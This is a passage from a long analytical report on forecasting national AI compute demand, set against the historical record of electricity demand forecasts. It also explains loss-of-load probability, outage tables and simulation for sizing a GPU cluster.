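DSIT's summary warns that Britain "could face a 5GW compute gap by 2030". DSIT got this figure by subtracting what McKinsey called base supply, 3.3 GW, from demand in the high scenario, 8.5 GW. McKinsey expected base supply and medium demand, 6.3 GW, which would leave a gap of 3 GW. With low demand, 5.1 GW, the gap would be 1.8 GW. A summary that gave the range of 1.8 to 5.2 GW, with 3 GW as the expected figure, would have been much more useful to a planner.

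Even the 3 GW gap may be too high. DSIT's chart of supply in the medium scenario adds up to 5.3 GW in 2030, which would leave a gap of only 1 GW. The 3.3 GW of base supply looks closer to the low scenario. If it kept growing at the same rate, it would reach about 5.5 to 6 GW in 2035, close to the low scenario's 5.4 GW and far from the medium scenario's 8.5 GW. DSIT does not explain the difference between the two supply figures.

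DSIT published all three supply figures for 2035, so anyone can work out the nine combinations. A minus sign in this table means a surplus.

| Shortfall in 2035 (GW) | Low supply (5.4) | Medium supply (8.5) | High supply (11.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand (7.4) | 2.0 | −1.1 | −3.6 |
| Medium demand (9.6) | 4.2 | 1.1 | −1.4 |
| High demand (13.6) | 8.2 | 5.1 | 2.6 |

Three of the nine combinations of demand and supply end in a surplus. The nine are probably not equally likely. Investors build more when they see more demand, so high demand with low supply and low demand with high supply are less likely. McKinsey's model does not link supply to demand, and DSIT did not weight the combinations.

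DSIT forecast a need for at least 6 GW of AI-capable capacity by 2030. But the energy department expected the electricity use of the entire commercial services sector to rise by only a little over 0.5 GW, according to e-mc2.gr's *UK departments at odds over energy demands of AI datacentres*. Energy secretary Ed Miliband told MPs that data centres' future demand was "inherently uncertain" but insisted that the government's modelling accounted for it, according to CIBSE Journal's *Miliband defends data centre emissions modelling*.

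### The twentyfold target

The UK government set its target of expanding the AI Research Resource twentyfold before the forecast was published. In January 2025, it accepted the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* recommendation to expand sovereign compute "by at least 20x by 2030", according to SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Six months later, DSIT wrote that a forecast surge in the public sector's use of AI underpinned the target. DSIT may have seen early results from McKinsey by January, but it has not said so.

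The surge is a rise of up to 22-fold between 2024 and 2030 in the high-demand scenario, which DSIT equates with an extra 420 exaFLOPs. (An exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations a second, and AI exaFLOPs count calculations at low precision.) In the same document's gigawatt figures, public-sector demand only doubles in the medium scenario, from 0.1 GW to 0.2 GW, and DSIT expects the public sector to need at most 0.2 GW by 2030. Rounding alone can't explain the difference, because figures that round to 0.1 and 0.2 GW differ by at most a factor of five.

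The exaFLOP figures suggest where the 22 came from. DSIT equates 6.1 GW of private demand with 12,000 exaFLOPs, so the public sector's 0.2 GW in 2030 is about 400. The 420 exaFLOPs should be only the increase in public-sector demand, but they are close to the total. If 420 is an increase of 21 times the starting level, that level was 20 exaFLOPs. This is close to the capacity of the two supercomputers Britain already had, which *UK public-sector AI compute* lists as 21 exaFLOPs for Isambard-AI and 1 for Dawn. DSIT may therefore have compared future demand with present supply and called the result growth in demand.

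Better chips are another possible explanation. If the public sector's 0.1 GW in 2024 consisted of old, inefficient machines, it could have delivered only 20 exaFLOPs, and 0.2 GW of 2030 chips could deliver twenty times as much. Outsiders can't check this because DSIT gives no figure in exaFLOPs for 2024 demand. The UK government also gives the target as 420 exaFLOPs, here meaning the total for the whole AI Research Resource, which is exactly twenty times Isambard-AI's 21 exaFLOPs.

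A larger problem is that McKinsey's public sector forecast covers public services, healthcare and defence, while the expansion is meant for researchers and start-ups, according to the UK government's *Expanding the AI Research Resource*. The main driver of the forecast is healthcare inference, such as a hospital running a finished model on its patients' scans.

The two groups overlap a little. National Health Service bodies can apply for time, and university teams like RETFound's build medical models. But a hospital needs a secure service that answers within seconds every day of the year, while the AI Research Resource gives out blocks of GPU-hours for three or six months, so the machines that the forecast is supposed to justify would probably never serve most of the forecast demand.

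DSIT partly acknowledges this. It wrote that the public sector alone would nearly fill the expanded resource in the high scenario, and that the programme could not also meet all the needs of education and small firms. If hospitals did use the new machines, researchers would find them almost full. If hospitals bought compute elsewhere, the case for a twentyfold expansion would depend on researchers' own demand, and DSIT's main evidence for that is a figure for UKRI's oversubscription that it does not define. A twentyfold expansion could still be about right for researchers, but to find out, DSIT would need to build up a forecast from the projects, tasks and realisation rates of the people who use the machines.

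### The corrected emissions forecast

The annex also forecast greenhouse gas emissions, and DSIT had to replace that forecast within a year. In July 2025, DSIT (2025) estimated that British AI compute would emit 0.025 to 0.142 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2035, less than 0.05 per cent of the country's total.

In March 2026, *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher* (Gabbatiss, 2026) compared DSIT's highest emissions figure with the electricity that 11.2 GW of AI computers would use. The figure implied less than 2 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, while the government's target for the grid in 2030 was 50 grams. This national figure was also lower than the emissions that Google and others had declared for single data centres in planning applications. DSIT deleted its figures after Carbon Brief, which published the analysis, contacted the department.

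In April 2026, DSIT published a new range of 34 to 123 million tonnes, or 0.9 to 3.4 per cent of national emissions. The top figure is about 870 times the old one, but that ratio overstates the mistake because the new range covers ten years. Bambridge (2026), in *UK quietly increases AI emissions forecast 100-fold*, took the old figure to be for 2035 alone. On that reading, the fair comparison is with a tenth of the new range, 3.4 to 12.3 million tonnes a year, which is 136 times the old figure at the low end and 87 times at the high end. Computer Weekly's *DSIT gets sums badly wrong on AI datacentre carbon footprint* (2026) also concluded that the change of unit accounted for a factor of ten and the error for a factor of about a hundred.

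DSIT's original chart suggests another explanation. Its title covers 2025 to 2035, and its vertical axis goes up to 160,000 "Thousands CO2". If that means thousands of tonnes over the whole period, the highest bar was about 142 million tonnes, not far from the new 123 million. Somebody may have read thousands of tonnes as tonnes, in which case the figure was wrong by a factor of a thousand and the period never changed. DSIT has not confirmed either explanation. Its *Compute Evidence Annex* (2026), which lists the changes, attributes them to "new analysis" and mentions no mistake.

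The correction did not change McKinsey's demand forecast, because the forecast is only an input to the emissions model. It also left a similar error in the water figures. The new text gives the AI sector's annual water use in 2035 as 0.1 to 0.5 trillion cubic metres, but the chart it refers to shows cumulative use over ten years. Even the lower figure, if it were annual, would be about 1,400 cubic metres per person in Britain. Checks like this one and Carbon Brief's take a few minutes and need no access to the model.

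### A European forecast

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the continent's future with AI, instead adds up the power of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 megawatts. By this count, Europe would have about 2 GW at the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, a tenfold rise. Over the same years, AI capacity in McKinsey's medium scenario for Britain rises about fivefold, from 0.7 to 3.7 GW.

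Much of the difference may come from how each treats announcements. Europe 2031 assumes that most announced projects will go ahead, while McKinsey allowed for slow grid connections and for announcements that come to nothing. The choice matters a great deal in Britain, where Gabbatiss reports that about 140 proposed data centres would need 50 GW, and that 71 of them, needing 20 GW, have financial commitments. Matikainen and Chanda count only half of that 20 GW in their central case. Europe 2031 says that its list could include too much capacity, because some projects may not go ahead, or too little, because some plans are secret.

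Europe 2031 checks its forecast against chip production, a step worth copying because extending a trend does not by itself account for physical limits. It forecasts that the world's AI capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW in 2031. If half the capacity of the machines that print the most advanced chips went to AI, they could produce enough chips for 390 to 430 GW over that period, so the forecast is high but physically possible.

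Unlike McKinsey, Europe 2031 forecasts only supply. Its 21 GW is the capacity developers hope to build, and European demand could be half or twice that. The forecast also gives no probabilities. Its alternative scenario, in which Europe aims for 15 per cent of the world's compute, describes a policy choice, not an upper limit on the forecast.

### How quickly the assumptions age

*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives Epoch's January 2026 estimate of yearly growth as 3.3-fold, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. By October, the estimate for the period since 2024 was 2.5-fold, below that interval. The interval measured how well the line fitted past sales, and a planner who used it as a range for future growth would have been wrong within ten months. Even its lower end gives about 20-fold growth over three years, compared with 16-fold at October's rate.

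The October rate may not last either. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown but could not rule out chance or a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet reported any sales of its new Rubin chips. Then Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, doubled in one quarter to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Europe 2031 forecasts that growth will keep slowing, to 1.25-fold a year by 2031. It has already cut the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast of 435 GW by 2030 to 370 GW a year later.

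Calculations per second are also becoming a less useful measure of computing capacity. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, depend heavily on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips, which this measure leaves out. Using an index that includes them, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A planner who had sized a machine for agents by calculations per second alone would have underestimated how much the newer chips could do.

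Demand from agents has grown even faster in at least one place. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A year of that growth would multiply usage by 4,096, so it cannot continue for long. But three more months would multiply it by eight, and no public procurement could respond that quickly.

OpenAI's researchers have far more money for this than a university team, and public users may never match their level of use. The pattern still undermines the usual formula. McKinsey counted how often a connected person interacts with a language model each day, which worked well enough when people typed questions into a chatbot. An agent can make thousands of model calls after one instruction and start other agents that do the same. The number of users is then a poor guide to demand, and the number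 of tasks per user has no obvious limit. An operator can prepare by recording which jobs agents submit and forecasting those jobs separately, with their own growth rate.

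## How far power forecasts have missed, and what it cost

In three years, the four-block cluster's peak demand could be from 10,800 to 86,400 GPUs, depending on the growth rate. The planner chose the possible rates by judgement, and public AI compute has too short a history to test them. For decades, electricity companies have published forecasts that look ten or twenty years ahead, so anyone can look up how far those forecasts missed, in which direction, and who paid for the errors.

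### Washington's unfinished reactors

Electricity use in the Pacific Northwest had historically grown by about 7 per cent a year, and the region's utilities expected that growth to continue through the 1970s, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Default for Washington Power?* (1983). Dams supplied most of their power, and good sites for new dams were running out. In 1968 the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the dams' output, and its customers announced a plan for 20 nuclear plants, two coal plants and much more hydropower by 1990. A consortium of public utilities, the Washington Public Power Supply System, set out to build five of the nuclear plants.

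Electricity use grew by 4 per cent a year in the 1970s, compared with the 7 per cent forecast. Over ten years, 7 per cent growth nearly doubles demand, while 4 per cent raises it by 48 per cent, so the forecast ended up about a third too high. By 1983, forecasters expected growth of only 2 per cent a year for the rest of the century.

The Northwest Power and Conservation Council, a planning body that Congress created in 1980, attributes part of the error to "straight-line thinking", in which forecasters assumed that the growth of the previous two or three years would continue. The forecasts were also circular. Bonneville prepared forecasts for many small utilities that had no forecasters of their own. Those utilities passed the numbers to a regional committee, which added them up and reported the total to Bonneville. The total seemed to be the independent judgement of the whole region, but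 it partly repeated Bonneville's own forecasts.

The utilities also assumed that customers would ignore price rises because power was so cheap. But the estimated cost of the five plants rose from $5 billion in 1975 to $24 billion in 1981. (The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco gives the first estimate as $7 billion.) As Bonneville and the utilities passed these costs on, the average retail price rose from 1.7 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1979 to 3.2 cents in 1983, which helped reduce the demand the plants were meant to meet.

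Seattle commissioned its own study, which came out in January 1976 and correctly predicted that people would use less electricity as prices rose. That July, the city council refused to join the fourth and fifth plants, while 88 other utilities signed contracts that bound them to pay even if the plants never ran. Bonneville had also paid an engineering firm to study energy conservation, and the firm found that conservation could cost as little as one-sixth as much as nuclear power. Bonneville withheld that study until October, after the utilities had signed.

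The consortium finished only one of the five plants. It abandoned the fourth and fifth in January 1982, and the Washington Supreme Court then ruled that the state's utilities had lacked the legal power to sign the contracts. In August 1983, the consortium defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds, at the time the largest municipal default in American history. The bondholders eventually got back about 10 cents on the dollar, according to The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS*. They and others sued the utilities, engineers, underwriters and energy forecasters for more than $7 billion in total, according to Financial History (2022).

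Electricity customers paid for the first and third plants, which the consortium stopped building when they were 65 and 76 per cent complete. Bonneville had guaranteed the plants' debt and recovers it through its rates. The two plants cost its customers $87 million in 2020, and payments on the programme run until 2044.

### Australia and Ghana after their blackouts

In Washington, people feared a shortage that never came. In Australia and Ghana, a real shortage came first and the overbuilding followed.

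Storms and extreme heat caused long power cuts in Queensland in 2004, and Sydney had a few short but very public ones. The next year, both state governments imposed stricter reliability standards on the local networks, the poles and wires that bring power to homes. The network in central Sydney had to keep running if any two of its parts failed. The New South Wales government set this rule without considering how much customers valued the extra reliability.

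*Down to the wire* (Wood, Blowers and Griffiths, 2018), a report for the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found that the value of the grid in eastern and southern Australia rose from about A$50 billion in 2005 to A$90 billion, after inflation. It judged up to A$20 billion of this excessive, nearly all of it in New South Wales and Queensland. Customers in those two states and Tasmania were paying A$100 to A$400 a year more than they should. Later reviews found the reliability standards too cautious.

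Demand forecasts were also much too high in the mid-to-late 2000s, but they explain only part of the excess. Networks in New South Wales and Queensland grew more than even the inflated forecasts would have required, while some networks elsewhere cut their building plans when demand fell short. The main difference was ownership. The value of assets per customer grew by 76 per cent in publicly owned networks and by 13 per cent in private ones. Where networks were publicly owned, the state government wrote the reliability rules, owned the companies that had to meet them and received their profits. For most of the period, the companies could also add everything they spent to the asset value on which customers paid a return.

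The companies argued that they were catching up after years of underspending. This was partly true, since a 2004 review found that too little had been spent on Queensland's urban network. Meher-Homji (2020) modelled prices at Ausgrid, the Sydney distributor, and attributed about half of its price increase from 2009 to factors including stricter reliability targets and overstated forecasts. In 2018 Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, recommended that the three states voluntarily write down the excess, which it estimated would save customers there at least A$100 a year.

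Ghana had a power supply crisis from 2014 to 2016, and the government signed contracts with private companies to build power stations. Many contracts required Ghana to pay for a fixed amount of power even if it went unused. In 2019, the finance minister, Ken Ofori-Atta, told parliament that the country had 5,083 megawatts of capacity and a peak demand of about 2,700, according to MyJoyOnline. That is a reserve margin of 88 per cent. Ghana was paying more than half a billion dollars a year for capacity it did not need.

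Ghana's surplus has been hard to remove. The Ministry of Energy's *Energy Sector Recovery Programme (ESRP)* (2023) listed its action on these payments as delayed. The World Bank's *Ghana Energy Sector Recovery Program* (2024) still described "significant excess generation capacity", when some of the contracts were about a decade old.

Ghana's government spent $1.47 billion in 2025 to rescue the energy sector, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *Ghana pays off billions in debt linked to World Bank-backed power sector* (2026). The group attributes the debts to demand that fell below projections and says that most of the money went to private power producers. But Graphic Online's *The energy-sector debt* puts the payments to those producers at $393 million and those to gas suppliers at about $480 million. The ministry also blamed a falling currency and poorly performing state companies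 for the sector's losses. Unused power stations therefore accounted for only part of the bill, which taxpayers and electricity customers paid while the contracts protected the investors.

### Shortages that a better demand forecast would not have prevented

South Africa ran short of power despite a correct forecast. In a 1998 white paper, the government expected the surplus capacity of Eskom, the state power company, to run out by about 2007. Ministers nevertheless stopped Eskom from building new power stations until 2004 while they looked for private investors, who did not come. Scheduled rolling blackouts, known as load shedding, began around the end of 2007. In January 2008, the big gold and platinum mines stopped work for several days. President Thabo Mbeki admitted that Eskom had been right and the government wrong.

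Load shedding returned repeatedly and was at its worst in 2023. By then, the main causes were breakdowns at old coal stations, and long delays and defects at two very large new ones. Businesses and households lost output and food, and paid for private generators.

California's grid operator cut off hundreds of thousands of customers on 14 and 15 August 2020, during a heatwave across the western United States. Demand was below the state's record, and on the first evening the cuts began after the day's peak had passed. The operator and two state agencies identified three causes. The heat was worse than planners had allowed for. Planning targets had not kept up with the growth of solar power, whose output fades in the early evening while air conditioners are still running. Some market practices hid how tight supply was, so power left the state when California needed it.

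California required a reserve margin of 15 per cent above the peak expected in an average year, and it had bought roughly that much. But the margin was set for the hour of peak demand, and the shortage came at a different hour. A computing centre could make a similar mistake if it counted all its GPUs as capacity for a user who needs a thousand of them in one connected block.

### How far ordinary forecasts miss

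Famous failures are a biased sample of power forecasts, because people rarely write about power stations that opened when they were needed. A study of ordinary utilities is a better guide to the usual error. *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning* (Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) compares the long-term plans that 12 western US utilities filed in the early and mid-2000s with what happened up to 2014.

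Eleven of the 12 utilities overestimated the growth in energy use. Over the whole period, the 12 forecasts ranged from 2 per cent below actual use to 19 per cent above it, and their combined total was 7.5 per cent too high. Peak demand was harder to predict. Of the 11 utilities that forecast it, eight were too high and two were too low.

The error grew with time. On a simple average, the utilities expected energy use to grow by 1.6 per cent a year, but it did not grow at all. At that rate, a forecast is about 5 per cent too high after three years and 17 per cent too high after ten.

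Nine of the utilities also published low and high forecasts. This table compares those forecasts with actual yearly growth in energy use, starting with the utility whose growth fell furthest below its low forecast.

| Utility | Actual growth | Forecast range | Expected growth | Actual minus low forecast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Public Service | −0.4% | 1.6% to 2.0% | 1.8% | −2.0 |
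| Idaho Power | −0.1% | 1.5% to 2.3% | 1.7% | −1.6 |
| Puget Sound Energy | −0.2% | 1.2% to 2.3% | 1.7% | −1.4 |
| Portland General Electric | 0.2% | 1.2% to 3.1% | 2.6% | −1.0 |
| Sierra Pacific | −0.9% | −0.2% to 2.5% | 1.4% | −0.7 |
| Avista | −0.1% | 0.3% to 2.9% | 1.7% | −0.4 |
| Seattle City Light | 0.2% | 0.3% to 1.9% | 1.1% | −0.1 |
| PacifiCorp | 1.3% | 1.1% to 2.1% | 1.9% | +0.2 |
| NorthWestern | 1.2% | −1.7% to 1.9% | 0.6% | +2.9 |

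Seven of the nine ended up below their own low forecast. If the low and high forecasts had been a P10 and a P90, only about two should have fallen outside the range, and not necessarily on the same side. Colorado's range was less than half a percentage point wide.

The recession that began in 2008 explains much of this. It hit all the utilities at once, so the table shows something closer to one large surprise than nine separate ones. Forecasters could hardly have predicted the timing. But although the utilities lowered their forecasts in each later plan, they kept overestimating because most of them expected the economy to recover as quickly as it had after earlier recessions.

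Several utilities bought their economic forecasts from the same few firms, so they made the same mistakes. One utility planner told Carvallo and colleagues that an outside provider had consistently overstated the economic recovery. The planner suspected that utilities liked third-party forecasts because they could use them to "deflect any future criticism". Many public forecasts of AI compute similarly start from Nvidia's sales, so forecasts that agree may all be repeating one estimate.

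Utilities with more industrial customers tended to have larger forecast errors. Factory owners usually tell their utility when they plan to open or expand, but rarely when they are about to close. Start-ups are likely to do the same with a public computing programme, since they have a reason to mention plans to grow but not that they are running out of money.

Utilities with more complex models had only somewhat smaller errors, and Carvallo and colleagues recommend working on how to handle uncertain demand before building more complicated forecasts. They also found that the utilities' purchases did not closely follow demand. Together, the utilities added about as much capacity as they had planned despite stalled demand, although some of it replaced 2.5 gigawatts of retiring plants. Revising a forecast does little good if the organisation cannot or will not change its purchases.

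### Forecasting the electricity that computers use

Forecasts of computing's electricity use also have a poor record. In 1999, Peter Huber and Mark Mills argued in Forbes that the internet already used about 8 per cent of American electricity and that the digital economy would use half of it within about a decade. Jonathan Koomey, who now warns about speculative data-centre applications, and colleagues at a national laboratory in Berkeley found that the estimate for the internet was about eight times too high.

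American power companies overbuilt gas-fired stations in the same years, mainly because investors rushed into newly deregulated markets. The internet was at most a supporting argument. Two large owners of such stations, NRG and Mirant, went bankrupt in 2003. Unlike Bonneville, the owners had no captive customers to bill, so shareholders and lenders took much of the loss.

Forecasters then made the opposite error. PJM runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from Chicago to the mid-Atlantic coast. For nearly a decade, its ten-year forecasts had peak demand and energy growing by less than 1 per cent a year, according to S&P Global (2026). They generally showed yearly generation rising by less than 60 terawatt-hours over ten years. From 2022 the forecasts turned sharply upwards, mainly because of data centres, and the 2026 forecast shows a rise of nearly 582 terawatt-hours. The sector models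 behind that forecast use data from 2015 to 2024, according to PJM's *Load Forecast Report* (2026), and that period contains little of the growth PJM now expects. Much of that growth therefore enters the forecast separately, as adjustments that utilities request for large customers.

In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast of the 2028 summer peak by 4.4 gigawatts, or 2.6 per cent, and lowered its forecasts for the other years up to 2032, according to PA Environment Daily (2026). But it raised its forecasts for later years, and now expects the peak to grow by 3.6 per cent a year, up from 3.1 per cent, and to reach about 222 gigawatts in 2036. From the same starting point, the extra half a percentage point a year would add roughly 10 gigawatts by 2036, more than twice the cut for 2028.

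Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* reported that some projects in the previous forecast, including data centres, did not yet have firm electric service or construction commitments. The headline overstates AI's role in the cut, at least for the first year. Large customers such as data centres accounted for 0.7 percentage points of the reduction for summer 2026, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). A weaker economic forecast accounted for another 0.5 points and electric cars for 0.1.

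PJM's new checks are simple enough for a computing programme to copy. PJM's *Large Load Adjustment Requests Summary* (2025) describes three of them:

- Only projects with firm commitments count in the market where PJM buys future capacity.
- A new data centre takes at least 36 months to reach its full demand.
- It then uses 70 per cent of its final capacity, unless the utility can support a different figure.

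The 70 per cent rule serves the same purpose as the realisation rates in the cluster example. After estimating that its region had about 40 per cent of the country's data centres in 2025, PJM also compared its total with national projections.

Forecasts like this may still be too low, and PJM's forecasters missed the last upturn. A company that will open a data centre in 2032 may not sign anything until 2029, so a forecast that counts only firm projects will leave it out. Some sites may also fill faster than 36 months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in each of two successive years, and Sevilla expects demand for AI services to exceed the supply of chips.

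The opposing argument is that developers have strong reasons to apply for more power than they will use, as the shrinking queue at AEP Ohio showed. The two arguments apply to different years, because speculative applications mostly inflate the forecast for the next few years, while the forecast for later years omits projects that nobody has announced yet. PJM's January revision lowered the forecast for the early years and raised it for the later ones, which is consistent with both arguments. A compute planner could likewise discount the requests already on file while keeping a high-demand scenario for the year the new machine opens.

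Outsiders will soon be able to judge PJM's adjustments, because it now plans to publish a report every May comparing its data-centre forecasts with actual use, according to Boyd (2026), in *Load Adjustment Accuracy Report*. The comparison is rough, since the older forecasts may include more than data centres and the records of actual use come from the utilities. PJM can also compare its own forecast with one that runs to 2047, which the consultancy Charles River Associates presented in July 2026. Stover and Patria (2026) explained the method the following month, in *Review of Data Center Forecast Methodology*. The consultants started with unconstrained growth, applied limits to it, and reconciled the result with a separate bottom-up forecast. A public computing programme could check its own forecasts at almost no cost by publishing each year's forecast of GPU-hours next to the hours that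 people used.

### Applying the record to chips

No one has a long record of forecasts for public compute, so applying the error in electricity forecasts to compute requires adaptation. One way is to measure growth in doublings. Utilities in the Northwest forecast almost one doubling in ten years, but actual growth was 0.57 of a doubling, or 58 per cent of the forecast.

Suppose the planner for the four-block cluster expects demand to double every year for three years, from 3,200 GPUs to 25,600. If only 58 per cent of the expected growth arrives, demand doubles about 1.7 times instead of three and reaches roughly 10,700 GPUs, so the forecast is 2.4 times actual demand. In the Northwest, the same relative miss made the forecast only a third too high after ten years, because electricity demand was growing much more slowly.

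The result almost equals the planner's slowest case, 10,800 GPUs, so a whole region has already made an error about that large. The 12 western utilities' forecasts missed by more on average, because they expected growth and got none. The planner should add a case in which demand stays at 3,200 GPUs. Moving 10 percentage points of weight to it from the slowest case would leave the P50 and P90 unchanged but show a 10% chance that the existing four blocks are enough.

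The record supports a high case as well. A PJM planner in 2021 who drew a range around 1 per cent growth would have missed the upturn. Electricity forecasts have tended to be too high in the periods researchers have studied most, but growth slowed in those periods. Whether they guessed too high or too low, forecasters extended a trend past the point where it broke. Public compute has a shorter lead time than a reactor, so a trend has less time to break before the machine opens. Washington's one finished plant took 13 years from the start of borrowing to first operation, against two and a half years for Edinburgh's supercomputer. But AI is growing so fast that a break within those two and a half years could throw a forecast off as much as a decade did in Washington.

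The problem of owners who bear little risk applies almost unchanged to national compute. A science ministry that buys a cluster spends taxpayers' money, the chip supplier gets paid either way, and the users pay nothing. Washington's customers saw their bills and cut their use, which exposed the error. Users of free compute get no bill, so an overestimate would show up only as idle chips, and only if the operator publishes its occupancy. The damage is easier to limit, though, because a government that pays for a cluster when it buys it can't leave behind a debt like Bonneville's. A long rental contract with minimum payments could put it closer to Ghana's position.

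Governments may also overreact to a shortage of compute, as Queensland and Ghana did to shortages of power. Many Australian networks expanded when materials and labour were expensive, and a ministry that orders chips during a rush, such as the one for the H100 in 2023, is likely to pay high prices too. The effects of buying too much compute would not last as long, because a cluster becomes obsolete within several years, whereas Ghana was still struggling with its power contracts years after the blackouts ended.

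A power station that opens too early can remain usable until demand catches up, and Washington's one finished reactor has run since 1984. Chips become obsolete sooner, but demand for compute may grow fast enough to use up a surplus before then. If demand doubles every year, a cluster twice as large as needed fills up in a year. If demand grows by 50% a year, that takes about 20 months. If demand stops growing, half the cluster stays idle until its chips are worthless.

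## Calculating the chance and size of a shortage

Even with a wide forecast, a planner can calculate how often a cluster of a given size would fall short and by how much. For simplicity, suppose that next year's demand for the four-block cluster will be 2,500, 3,500 or 4,500 GPUs, with chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. These levels replace the single peak of 3,200 GPUs used so far. Each 1,000-GPU block works 95 per cent of the time. Average demand is 3,000 GPUs, so the 4,000-GPU cluster has a reserve margin of 33 per cent, which looks comfortable.

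### Three measures of shortage

The loss-of-load probability (LOLP) is the chance that demand exceeds available capacity in a given period, such as a day. D'Annunzio (2009), in *Generation Adequacy Assessment of Power Systems with Significant Wind Generation*, a doctoral dissertation, gives the standard formula:

LOLP = P(X > C − L)

Here C is total capacity, L is demand and X is the capacity that is out of service because of breakdowns. A shortage occurs when X is greater than C − L.

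The loss-of-load expectation (LOLE) is the expected number of periods with a shortage in a year. Planners get it by adding up the probabilities for each period:

LOLE = LOLP on day 1 + LOLP on day 2 + … + LOLP on day 365

Expected unserved energy is the average amount of demand that the system fails to meet in a year. For compute, planners can count it in GPU-hours:

unserved GPU-hours = average number of GPUs short × 8,760 hours

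Planners can calculate LOLE in days or in hours. D'Annunzio shows that multiplying the days by 24 gives the right number of hours only if demand and capacity stay constant throughout each day. The cluster example assumes this for simplicity, but real systems rarely work that way. A grid that runs short for two hours on one evening has one shortage day and two shortage hours. *Metrics Explainers*, from EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, therefore warns against treating "one day in ten years" as the same standard as "24 hours in ten years", which is much looser.

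Neither LOLP nor LOLE takes the size of a shortage into account. *New Resource Adequacy Criteria for the Energy Transition* (Stenclik, 2024) compares California's power cuts of August 2020 with those in Texas during a winter storm in February 2021. Texas had four shortage days, only twice as many as California, but it failed to deliver 990,000 megawatt-hours, about 370 times as much.

Unserved energy measures the size of shortages but not their frequency. A cluster that runs 500 GPUs short for 20 days and one that runs 2,000 short for five days both leave 240,000 GPU-hours unserved. The first shortage might slightly delay many small projects, while the second could stop several large ones.

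The choice of measure can also change what a planner buys. In one simulation of PJM's grid, summer had 67 per cent of the shortage days but winter had 68 per cent of the unserved energy. A planner who looked only at shortage days would favour equipment that helps on summer evenings, and one who looked only at unserved energy would prepare for long cold spells.

### Building an outage table

To calculate these measures, a planner first needs the chance of losing each amount of capacity. Grid planners put these chances in a capacity outage table, which they build by adding one power station at a time. With blocks of GPUs, the rule for each new block is:

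new chance of losing at least x = 0.95 × (old chance of losing at least x) + 0.05 × (old chance of losing at least x − 1,000)

The first term applies when the new block works, so the older blocks must account for the whole loss. The second applies when the new block fails, so the older blocks need to lose 1,000 fewer GPUs.

With one block, the chance of losing at least 1,000 GPUs is 5 per cent. Adding a second block raises it to 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 100% = 9.75 per cent, and the chance of losing both blocks is 0.05 × 5% = 0.25 per cent. The planner repeats the calculation for two more blocks to complete the table.

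| GPUs out of service | One block | Two blocks | Three blocks | Four blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 5% | 9.75% | 14.26% | 18.55% |
| At least 2,000 | | 0.25% | 0.73% | 1.40% |
| At least 3,000 | | | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| All 4,000 | | | | 0.0006% |

This method also works for a system whose parts have different sizes and failure rates, though it is hardly necessary for four identical blocks. If a block sometimes runs at half capacity, the rule has a third term.

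### The result for four blocks and for five

Comparing each demand level with the last column shows when the cluster falls short. If demand is 2,500 GPUs, this happens only if at least two blocks fail. If demand is 3,500, one failure is enough. If demand is 4,500, the cluster is short even when every block works.

| Demand (GPUs) | Chance of this demand | Chance of a shortage | Average number of GPUs short |
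|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 60% | 1.4% | 7.5 |
| 3,500 | 30% | 18.5% | 107 |
| 4,500 | 10% | 100% | 700 |

The last column averages over all days, including those with no shortage. When demand is 3,500 GPUs, the cluster is 500 short when one block is out (17.1 per cent of the time), 1,500 short when two are out (1.35 per cent) and 2,500 short when three are out (0.05 per cent). Multiplying each shortage by its probability and adding the results gives an average of about 107 GPUs.

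Weighting the rows by the chance of each demand level gives the overall LOLP:

0.6 × 1.4% + 0.3 × 18.5% + 0.1 × 100% = 16.4 per cent

Over 365 days, that gives a LOLE of about 60 shortage days. The same weighting gives an average shortfall of 107 GPUs, which happens to match the middle row. This adds up to 934,000 unserved GPU-hours a year, or 3.6 per cent of demand. EPRI suggests dividing unserved energy by shortage hours to find the typical depth of a shortage. Here that is 650 GPUs, well over half a block.

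A fifth block would cut the LOLE to 11 days and the unserved work to 156,000 GPU-hours, or 0.6 per cent of demand. The block could deliver about 8.3 million GPU-hours a year but would reduce unserved work by only 778,000, so fewer than one in ten of its hours would go to work the cluster could not otherwise have done. Whether to buy it depends on what that extra work is worth.

### Random simulation

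An outage table does not keep track of time, so it cannot show how long a shortage lasts or what happens to the work left over from the day before. For that, planners use random simulation, also called the Monte Carlo method. For the cluster, a simple version has five steps:

1. Draw a demand level for the year, using the chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent.
2. For each day, draw a random number for each block and switch the block off 5 per cent of the time.
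3. Compare the working GPUs with demand, and record any shortage and its size.
4. Add up the shortage days and unserved GPU-hours for the year.
5. Repeat for thousands of years, then average the totals.

The average should approach 60 days, but slowly, because the simulated years differ so much. It would typically be off by about ten days with 100 simulated years and by about one day with 10,000.

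Simulations range from a snapshot of the peak hour to a chronological model of a whole year, according to *Resource Adequacy Background*, a guide from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies. A public computing programme would benefit from a chronological model, which could keep a failed block out of service until engineers repair it, carry unfinished jobs into the next day and use real job sizes from the operator's logs. D'Annunzio preferred tables in 2009 partly because simulations took so long to run, but a modern computer can simulate a few thousand GPUs quickly.

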